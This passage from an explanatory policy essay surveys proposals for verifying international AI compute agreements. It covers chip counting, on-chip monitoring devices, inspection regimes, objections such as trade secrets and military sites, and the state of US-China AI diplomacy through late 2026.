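Physical counting needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most of the methods they review need years of research first. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could develop and test one design, a secure processor attached to each chip, in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, the draft treaty's commentary cited an estimate of two to five years for reliable mechanisms inside the chips and reported no known significant progress since.

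Baker and colleagues also think the methods that rely on people are the closest to being ready, but they are less confident than Scher and Thiergart that whistleblower programs and interviews work. They say it is unclear how effective these methods are, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. This caution seems right for a state project, which can choose its staff for loyalty and punish their families.

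The proposals differ even more in how far inspectors should intrude. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) take as a model the New START nuclear treaty, which let each side carry out 18 inspections a year under strict rules about what inspectors could count. Baker and colleagues would monitor only projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on small users. The draft treaty would apply to 16 chips or more and give inspectors continuous access. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

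Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, including *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues at the University of Oxford. The report shares the draft treaty's cameras, devices on and around the chips, and official approval before training, but doesn't include moving chips into central facilities or a switch for disabling them remotely. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, so there is much more agreement about visiting data centers than about controlling what happens in them.

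Much of the technology for monitoring compute use remains unproven. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed pilot programs and attempts to defeat the devices among the work still to be done. In November 2026, the Safe AI Forum paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues) still called for more research and testing to find arrangements that both countries could accept.

### Objections and replies

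Developers worry that inspectors will steal trade secrets, such as their models or methods. Counting chips carries little risk, since an inspector can read a serial number without seeing any software. The risk is much greater when inspectors monitor how the chips are used. For any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the draft treaty would require a report with all the training code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve it at the site. They could not remove data or storage devices, but they could remember what they read. Shavit's fingerprints would reveal less, if the unsolved technical problems can be solved.

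**Military sites.** Armed forces and intelligence agencies will not want foreigners in their data centers. The draft treaty would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. Inspectors could also stay outside and check what enters and leaves, as they did at the missile plants. These checks could show that the number of chips hasn't changed since an agreed first count, but they would reveal little about how the chips are used. A government that wanted to break the agreement would have good reason to do it at a military site, so exempting these sites would weaken the system.

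Governments could afford inspections, even with continuous monitoring. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could detect any training run of about 10^25 FLOP in a world with 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100. At $300,000 each, they would cost about $70 million a year, less than two days' rent for Colossus 1. Continuous monitoring would cost more. American nuclear power plants have two resident inspectors each, and the same arrangement at the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database would take 192 people, plus any needed for smaller sites. The cost to owners could be much greater, especially if they had to move their chips or switch them off.

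A country can decline to join, or join and later stop cooperating. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty's inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Shavit argues that refusing an inspection would suggest guilt, as it does in a financial audit. The draft treaty adds an incentive to join by stopping chip sales to countries outside it. This could persuade most countries, which depend on imported chips, but it would have less effect on China, which makes some of its own, and almost none on the United States. An agreement that lacked either country would leave out a large part of the world's compute.

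A government can inspect companies at home without a treaty. A domestic inspector can get a court order, and the company can't block the visit. Domestic inspection could show whether the counting methods work before two rival countries had to rely on them, but it would not reveal what another country is doing.

### What governments had agreed to by December 2026

Recent diplomacy between the US and China has produced no known right to inspect a data center. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two countries agreed later that month to set up a regular dialogue on AI and an incident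 channel. Such a channel lets one government warn the other about an accident, but neither can use it to check whether a warning is complete.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two presidents reached this agreement in November, but that neither side explained how it would work. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, so an inspector would have nothing to check compliance against.

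MIRI's researchers suggest building up to their treaty in stages. The second stage begins with secure communication between senior officials, similar to the incident channel. It also includes yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, with the locations and capacities of the data centers. Washington and Beijing have not announced any exchange of such reports, which suggests the talks still have far to go.

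The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron's office released on November 9, has more signatories but is no more binding. The Dutch government classifies its copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), as a diplomatic statement. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", shutdown mechanisms and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Outside testing could give evaluators access to a model, but would not entitle them to see the machines that trained it.

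On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Guterres can't bind the member states, and independent oversight could mean anything from a panel of experts to a corps of inspectors.
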